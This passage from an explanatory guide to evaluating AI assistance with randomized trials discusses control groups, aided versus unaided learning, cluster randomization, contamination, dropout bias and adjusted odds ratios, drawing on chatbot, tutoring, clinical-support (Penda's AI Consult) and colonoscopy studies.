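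People on a waiting list can also do worse than they would have outside the trial. Someone who expects to get an app in a month may put off looking for other help, and may give gloomier answers on the questionnaires because they feel left out. If the same people would have improved by 3 points without being put on a list, the chatbot's effect compared with ordinary life is 3 points rather than 4. Researchers can't keep participants from knowing that they are on a waiting list. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a waiting-list trial in which the assessors did not know who was in which group, but this offers limited protection when participants report their own feelings.

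Still, a waiting list is much better than no comparison group. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a six-week trial that randomly assigned 486 US students to a well-being app called Flourish or a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) explains that the researchers wanted to know whether the app raised well-being or protected it from decline. If students usually feel worse as a term goes on, an app that keeps them steady is helping, but a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

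Trials with active controls answer narrower questions. In the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives the difference as about 0.44 standard deviations and reports no significant difference in anxiety. *Safety and User Experience* describes a later trial with 160 people that isolated what generative AI adds by comparing a version of Woebot that used it with one that followed fixed rules.

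A trial can include both kinds of control. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments only. Comparing the therapy chatbot group with the assessments-only group gives the effect of the whole package, and comparing it with the ChatGPT group gives the effect of the therapeutic design. But with about 60 people per group, a trial can easily miss a modest difference.

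Reviews that pool many trials usually mix the two kinds of control, so their averages have no single baseline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomized trials and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). They expect the true effect in a new setting to fall between -0.85 and 1.67, a range that includes serious harm and very large benefits. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, found that rule-based chatbots reduced depression more than a waiting list or no treatment. For chatbots based on language models, they estimated an overall effect on depression of 0.41, with an interval from -0.73 to 1.55.

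In 2026, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reported an average reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.62), but almost none in anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, also from 2026, reported a reduction in depression of 0.46, with an interval that includes zero (-0.10 to 1.02). These chatbots probably help some people with depression more than a mixture of waiting lists and modest alternatives would. The pooled figures are much weaker evidence that these chatbots help more than a friendly general-purpose chatbot.

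### Business advice that helped some owners and hurt others

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports a trial of business advice in Kenya. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners and gave half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, as they recount in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The control group got a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024), so the trial measured the AI's effect relative to ordinary written advice.

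Otis and colleagues found that the AI had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero when small firms' incomes vary so much.

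The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they put into practice. The researchers randomized access to the adviser, not the choice of suggestions, so this explanation is less certain than the difference it explains. It fits the idea that the value of advice is limited by how well the user can choose from it. An evaluator who expects such a difference should record how people were doing beforehand and plan to report the groups separately.

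### Matching the comparison to the claim

If a health service wants to recommend a chatbot to the public on the grounds that people will make better decisions with it, the comparison group should use its usual sources, as in the Oxford trial. The researchers should record what those sources were, including whether search engines showed AI answers.

A developer who claims that the *content* of its advice or therapy works needs a comparison group that talks for just as long, with an equally friendly chatbot, about something else. The UK trial's hobby group comes close. If the two groups do equally well, the content added nothing measurable, but the conversation may still have been better than being alone.

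A trial can support the claim that a chatbot can *replace* a counsellor only if some participants see a counsellor and the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin beforehand. Such trials need to be large. One trial in the review by Zhang and colleagues compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for 124 parents in Hong Kong. With 62 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.35 standard deviations either way. The average benefit in the review was 0.30, so even if the trial found no difference, it could not rule out that the chatbot was worse than the hotline by that full amount.

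A chatbot may also replace professionals unintentionally, if its users stop looking for a therapist. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) raises this concern in a trial of a mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women in psychological distress. If people give up therapy because they have the app, that is part of the app's effect, so an evaluator should compare the two groups' therapy sessions as well as their symptoms.

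## Measuring help while the AI is present and after it is taken away

A study of learning can measure whether people do better work while they have the AI, and whether they later do better without it than if they had never had it. The results can differ. For example, an AI that writes a student's proofs improves the homework without teaching the student to write proofs.

To measure *aided performance*, an evaluator compares people who do a task with the AI to people who do it without. To measure learning, the evaluator takes the AI away and compares the *unaided performance* of people who practised with it to that of people who practised in the usual way.

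A firm whose staff will always have the AI may care mostly about aided performance. A school preparing pupils for a closed-book exam cares about unaided performance, and so does a firm whose staff have to catch the AI's mistakes. Usage data from AI products are little help to the school or the second firm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the use of existing skills is far easier to see in these data than the formation of new ones.

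### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school that measured help both while the AI was present and after it was taken away. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

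The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes had their textbook and notes. A second group could also chat with GPT-4 through an interface much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor, a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

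| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

The scores in the last two rows are the control average plus the estimated effect. The estimated harm from unrestricted GPT-4 is 5.4 points, which is how much lower those pupils scored on the exam than the control group (95% interval roughly 1 to 10 points). They also scored 15 points lower on the exam than in practice, but that drop doesn't measure harm, because anyone does worse after losing a helper. They may have learned something from the session, but less than they would have from practising with the textbook, so the 5.4-point gap doesn't mean that they forgot maths they already knew.

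The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but there is no sign that it taught pupils more than the textbook did. The interval for its effect on exam scores runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher, so it removed most or all of the harm.

The two AI tools differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the unrestricted version for answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have taught pupils wrong methods. But the exam loss was not significantly larger on the kinds of problem where it tended to make logical errors, by far its most common mistakes, though there was a weak sign of a larger loss where it made arithmetic errors. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that they used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a newer model that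 solved every problem correctly would raise practice scores further but wouldn't fix the exam scores.

### Less skill or less effort

Someone who has just lost access to an AI assistant may do badly because they learned less or because they try less. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults. One group solved a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar that already contained the answers. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

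| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version had a flaw in how it screened out people who couldn't do basic fractions. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant could pass that check by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably stronger to begin with. In the second version, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a test given before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still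 statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would account for about half the loss. The rest could come from less practice, since the control group had worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the solutions to those they got wrong.

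Ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't do lasting damage to anyone's ability to do fractions. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, and they took the test immediately after losing a tool that had been doing the work for them. The experiments are good evidence that people try less hard in the minutes after losing AI help, but the researchers acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

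### Students who learned more with AI

The trial by Contractor and Reyes points in the opposite direction from the Turkish one. Undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a short essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use web search, Wikipedia and the college library's website.

The gain on the immediate test, which allowed no resources, was 0.28 standard deviations. On an unannounced test a week later, it was 0.21 standard deviations, or 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.068). Unrestricted GPT-4, by comparison, lowered the Turkish pupils' exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Graders rated essays written with AI access 0.34 standard deviations higher, and essays the same students wrote unaided a week later 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083).

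The estimate of the immediate gain is probably a little too high. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to admit to using forbidden resources during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain, and leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no cheating on the later test, so its result is better evidence of learning, even though it is less precise.

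Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized trials that tested learners without AI after they had used it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The Turkish loss is therefore not typical, although many of these trials used specially designed tutors and the comparison groups varied.

### What study time explains

Both groups of undergraduates spent about 33 minutes studying, so the trial measured how much they learned in a fixed amount of time. It doesn't show what happens when students use AI to finish sooner. Suppose a student learns ten things an hour without AI and twelve with it. If the AI also cuts an hour of homework to 40 minutes, the student learns eight things instead of ten.

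This seems to happen in ordinary study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

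In supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% over the same period, again relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% right, they would now get about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, so an evaluator who relied on those tests would have reported a large improvement. Rismanchian and colleagues infer AI use from these patterns without observing it, and the supervised result is imprecise (the fall could be as small as 2%). But the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests would be hard to explain without AI.

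Strömberg and colleagues found a similar split among 26,811 Chinese secondary students, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored the same. This supports the study-time explanation but doesn't settle it, because students who rush may differ in other ways.

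In the proof-course trial by Chen and colleagues, which randomized access during ordinary coursework, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework but showed no detectable gain on the next exam. Its estimated score on that exam was 2.47 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher, so the result is compatible with a sizeable loss in learning but only a small gain. Students in the later group could use other chatbots for their homework, which may have narrowed both differences.

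Study time probably explains less of the contrast between the Turkish pupils and the American undergraduates, because the pupils also practised within a class session of fixed length. A trial with programmers shows that equal time doesn't guarantee equal learning either.

### What the type of use explains

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

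Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

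Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%, about as well as the control group or better. But only two to seven people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves.

The undergraduates' results have the same weakness, since only seven students had the AI write their essays. Their ratings were 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's.

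The second fractions experiment shows that such comparisons can mislead. People who had the AI but reported not using it later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group, even though both groups had worked without AI. Some of the differences between groups must therefore come from the kind of person who chooses each type of use. People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints, but these results alone don't show that asking for answers does harm.

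Randomly assigning learners to a type of use gives better evidence. One experiment compared the guarded and unrestricted versions of GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes identified five more that steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, for example by making them take notes. In four of the six, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two showed no clear gain.

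The trials therefore probably disagree partly because students asked for different things. The Turkish pupils mostly wanted answers, while the undergraduates most often asked for explanations. Instructions may matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and rewarded correct test answers, whereas Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee. The trials also differ in subject, age and what the control group could use, so the disagreement can't be attributed entirely to any one difference.

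### A procedure for measuring both

Suppose a college wants to know whether to give students a chatbot for a statistics course.

1. Test everyone without AI before the course starts. Base any exclusions on this test, because a score earned with AI help can hide a weak student.
2. Randomly choose who gets the chatbot, let the others study as they normally would, and grade both groups' coursework. This measures aided performance.
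3. Decide what to do about time. To find out whether an hour with the chatbot teaches more than an hour without it, give both groups the same hours. To find out what would happen if the college introduced it, let students choose their hours and record them.
4. Give both groups a supervised test without AI, using new problems. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated adults who had used AI for a task did 0.171 standard deviations better on unaided questions straight afterwards. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so the researchers describe the gain as "carry over" rather than learning.
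5. Test both groups again after a delay. A week is enough to show whether an immediate gain fades quickly, but a claim about lasting skill needs longer. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes testing people's judgement months later, on topics they haven't practised.
6. Say which result the claim rests on. *Verification Learning Theory* describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more without it than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. That result supports the claim that GPT-4 helped them *do* data science, but not that it helped them *learn* it.

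## Running a randomized trial of AI assistance

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable only at the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 recommendations for designing, running and reporting trials of AI. Most come from fields that have long used trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 makes AI trials better. Two studies of one medical tool show how much these choices matter.

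### Two studies of AI Consult

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of the patients. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o, which checks for mistakes and gaps. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes every decision.

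*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda described the rollout of the tool, AI Consult, as quality improvement, but it randomly chose which half of the clinicians in each clinic got it. Physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

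Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered a survey, and all 36 said that it had improved their care. Among patients whom Penda reached by phone eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group were not feeling better. That difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

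Four days after that study ended, a trial of the same tool began with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of Kenyan physicians again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients) and 2.0% of the control group (94 of 4,654).

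Both studies found better notes, and neither found a clear change in patients' health. The 2025 study seemed more successful because its headline result came from the notes. The guidelines recommend choosing one main outcome before the trial, to match the decision the trial will inform. If Penda wants healthier patients, the main outcome has to measure patients' health.

What patients do after a visit can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate medicine looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably satisfied because they got the medicine they had hoped for, even though they didn't need it.

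### Choosing what to randomize

Penda could have randomized patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomizing patients would have given the most precise estimate, but each clinician would then have treated some patients with AI Consult and others without it, and would have applied what they learned from the tool to both groups.

The 2025 study shows that clinicians learned from AI Consult. Penda also ran the tool for the control group, recording the warnings without showing them to clinicians. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which the AI's first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%. In the control group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. If the same clinicians had treated both groups of patients, the control patients would have benefited from that learning too, and the study would have understated the tool's effect.

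Both studies therefore used *cluster randomization*, which assigns people in groups. Each cluster was one clinician's patients. This reduces precision, because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians.

Suppose each clinician sees *m* patients whose outcomes have variance σ². The variance of the sum of those outcomes is made up of *m* variances and *m*(*m* - 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the clinician's average:

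variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m - 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies it by the part in square brackets, called the *design effect*. The trial's analysis included 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the sample gives about the same precision as an uncorrelated sample half its size. The table applies the same correlation to clinics for comparison.

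| Unit randomized | Units | Patients per unit | Design effect | Worth this many independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9,347 | 1 | 1.0 | 9,347 |
| Clinician | 103 | 91 | 1.9 | about 4,900 |
| Clinic | 16 | 584 | 6.8 | about 1,400 |

Recruiting more patients for each clinician soon adds little precision. However large *m* gets, one clinician's patients never provide more information than 1/ρ independent patients would, which is 100 in this example. Randomizing clinics would have kept colleagues from influencing each other but made the estimate much less precise, so randomizing clinicians was a sensible compromise.

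### Fixing the model and everything that comes with it

A trial estimates the effect of whatever the AI group received, so the evaluator should use one version of the model and record its settings and instructions. In the 2025 study, Penda adjusted the AI's instructions and made the tool faster during the first month, and Korom and colleagues left that month out of their main analysis. Setting aside an initial period for adjustments and excluding it from the main analysis is a good way to handle a tool that still needs work.

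Agweyu and colleagues published the model's instructions and settings. They identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but their trial began on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the release date is a mistake (OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024). Anyone repeating the trial would need to know which is true.

Help that comes with the AI is also part of the treatment. From March 2025, Penda coached clinicians in the AI group, praised those who used the tool well and showed each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the month before this began and 16% afterwards. The AI group's visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the control group. The 16% is therefore the effect of the tool together with coaching and longer visits. To find out what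 the AI adds to coaching, Penda would have needed to coach the control group too.

Keeping the AI system's version fixed during a trial makes the result easier to interpret, but the result goes out of date as the system changes. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, propose running small, quick trials repeatedly as a product changes and combining the results. They tested the idea on Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science (GCSEs are exams that pupils in England take at about 16). Researchers need to record which version each trial tested, or they can't tell whether a change in the results came from the product or the pupils.

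### Keeping AI out of the control group

If the control group uses AI, it no longer shows what would happen without it, a problem called *contamination*. Penda tied AI Consult to each clinician's login, but a configuration error briefly turned it on for some control clinicians, leading to 45 recorded violations. Clinicians with AI could also pass on what they had learned to control clinicians in the same clinic. One clinician in the 2025 study wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

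The 2025 study may have been a larger source of contamination. It took place in nearly all the same clinics, so some of the control clinicians in the 2026 trial had probably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. If they remembered what they had learned from it, they gave their patients better care than clinicians who had never used it would have.

Keeping the control group from using AI is harder when participants work on their own computers, and some people now refuse to join a trial if they might have to work without it. The guidelines recommend monitoring AI use in both groups with activity logs or screen recordings.

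Suppose that using an AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. In the AI group 80% of people use it, and so do 30% of the control group:

- AI group: 50 + 0.80 × 10 = 58%
- Control group: 50 + 0.30 × 10 = 53%

The trial shows a difference of 5 points rather than 10. This is the *intention-to-treat effect*, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It is the right figure for an organization deciding whether to offer access to people who would behave in the same way. To estimate the effect of *using* the AI, divide by the difference in use:

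effect of use = 5 / (0.80 - 0.30) = 10 points

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment affects outcomes only by changing who uses the AI. If people in the control group give up because they feel left out, the correction enlarges that effect too.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using the AI only if assigned to go without it.
- One person's use doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.
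- The evaluator knows who used the AI. If only 10% of the control group admitted to it, the correction would give 5 / 0.70, or about 7 points.

Even then, the 10 points apply only to the half of participants whose use of the AI depended on their assignment. Another 30% would have used it in either group and 20% in neither, and the trial can't show how much the AI would help them.

The correction doesn't recover the lost precision. If the 5-point estimate has a margin of error of 4 points, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 8. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting a 10-point one. The guidelines therefore make the intention-to-treat effect the main result and the corrected figure a check.

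Contamination makes harm as well as benefit harder to detect, so finding no harm in a trial where many control participants used the AI is weak evidence that the AI is safe.

Dropping everyone who didn't use the AI as intended brings back selection bias. The original evaluation of Medly reported larger effects when it limited the AI group to pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues don't treat those figures as causal, because keener pupils may answer more questions.

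In 1,000 visits with red warnings from AI Consult that the expert panel reviewed, clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The intention-to-treat effect includes all of these visits, since Penda would get the same mixture if it gave the tool to everyone. However, the 2026 analysis departed from strict intention-to-treat by leaving out 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups and 254 who had seen several from the same group. Patients who need a second clinician may be sicker than average, although the 254 were split almost evenly between the groups.

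### Blinding the people who judge the results

Graders who know which work involved AI may mark it differently. The 108 physicians who rated notes for Korom and colleagues did not know which visits had involved AI Consult, or even that the study was about AI.

But blinding can't remove the AI's effect on the notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the control group. A clinician who asks about a symptom but doesn't write down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. History-taking errors, which are especially easy to confuse with missing notes, fell by 32%, twice as much as diagnostic errors. Some of the measured improvement therefore probably came from better record-keeping rather than better care.

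OpenAI's own models also graded the notes, and estimated that treatment errors fell by 19% and 22%, compared with the physicians' estimate of 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because AI Consult, itself based on a language model, had already checked the notes. The physicians were also not very consistent with one another in judging whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

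The 2026 trial relied less on the notes for its main outcome. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians decided which problems counted as treatment failures. Neither the researchers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. In the Medly trial, by contrast, an AI marked the final test, and the pupils' own class teacher checked the marks and could change them. Having another teacher mark the tests with the names removed would have been an inexpensive improvement.

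### Why the adjusted result points the other way

News of the 2026 trial gave readers different impressions. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put the failure rates at 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant.

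The 23% comes from an *odds ratio*. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, and the odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's. The raw counts give an odds ratio of (102/4,591) / (94/4,560) = 1.08, which is slightly worse for the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or 23% lower odds of failure with AI.

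An adjustment can reverse a result when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The trial's largest clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Another clinic, Pipeline, supplied 90 and 585. Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which AI cuts failures by a quarter in each:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
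| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI appears harmful in the bottom row only because most patients in the AI group came from the clinic where failure was more common. This is called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic. It also accounts for differences in failure rates between clinicians, so that one busy clinician with many failures doesn't dominate the result.

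This probably happened in the Penda trial, though confirming it would require the number of failures in each group at each clinic. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the main analysis rather than one chosen later. But when adjustment changes a result this much, the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Some clinics also have very little data for comparing the groups. Kawangware had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group, where a 2% failure rate would produce less than one failure.

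Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favored AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and that average favored AI Consult.

The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore makes a large increase in failures unlikely, but it can't distinguish a worthwhile benefit from none. Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", which is too strong. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

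If the true odds ratio is 0.77 and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.01, a trial would need roughly 50,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At 91 patients per clinician, that is about 550 clinicians, over five times as many as took part. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer still, would take more than 100,000 patients.

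Randomizing clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would probably have reduced the imbalance. The evaluator should also state before the trial which adjustments the main analysis will make. Otherwise, they could see both 1.08 and 0.77 and report whichever they prefer as the main result. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the adjustment matters.

The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect then requires about 70% more participants. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, but it doesn't correct for a poor outcome measure. For example, the reduction in diagnostic errors in the 2025 study meets the threshold (p = 0.001) but may still partly reflect better record-keeping.

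### When more people leave one group

In the Medly trial, 929 pupils took a first test, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to use Medly for about half an hour a week or to revise the same topic in any other way they liked, including with other learning apps. Only 644 took the final test four weeks later; 27.7% of the AI group and 33.2% of the control group did not take it. Among those who did, the AI group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the control group 11.39, after adjusting for the first test. The difference was 2.56 marks (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73), or 0.33 standard deviations.

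The control group's average of 11.39 is meant to estimate how the AI group would have done without Medly, but it includes only the control pupils who stayed in the trial. If able pupils lost interest and dropped out because they didn't get the new tool, the control average fell, and Medly looks more effective than it is.

In an unfavorable case, unequal dropout would account for nearly half of the measured effect. Suppose that Medly kept 5.5% of the AI group's pupils in the trial who would have left if they had been in the control group. They would make up 7.6% of the AI group's finishers. If they were also its highest scorers, and scores follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the group's average by about 1.2 marks, leaving an effect of about 1.4.

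Equal losses would not have guaranteed a fair comparison, because different kinds of pupils can leave each group. For the average effect on everyone who started to be zero, the missing control pupils would have had to score about six marks more on average than the missing AI pupils (for example, 14 against 8), which seems unlikely. A gap of three marks, such as 13 against 10, is easier to believe and would cut the effect to about 0.9 marks. Some of the losses probably didn't bias the comparison, because a teacher who never gave the final test removed pupils from both groups. The evaluation, which Medly paid for, gives encouraging but uncertain evidence that the company's tutor works better than ordinary revision in the short term.

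The best protection against bias from dropout is to keep testing people even after they stop using the AI. If some still miss the final test, the evaluator can compare the first-test scores of those who left each group, then work out how different their final scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

Losing contact with even a small share of patients matters when the outcome is rare. In the 2026 AI Consult trial, the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group (about 1.2%) and 29 in the control group (about 0.6%). The raw difference between the groups was only eight failures, and patients in hospital may be less likely to answer the phone.

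## When the comparison group has itself been changed by AI

Using an AI may change how people work without it, as may have happened to some control clinicians in the 2026 trial of AI Consult. An evaluator can compare AI-assisted work with unaided work from the same period (a *concurrent baseline*) or from before the AI arrived (a *historical baseline*). In a Polish study of colonoscopies, AI looked helpful against the concurrent baseline and harmful against the historical one.

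### Three detection rates from four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that installed an AI system in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The system marks suspected growths on the screen. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers used records from about three months before and three months after installation, leaving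 out each centre's first 100 examinations after it.

| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Compared with unaided examinations in the same months, AI raised the detection rate by 2.9 percentage points. Compared with unaided examinations before it arrived, the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower. The two results differ by the change in unaided work:

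AI-assisted now - unaided before = (AI-assisted now - unaided now) + (unaided now - unaided before)

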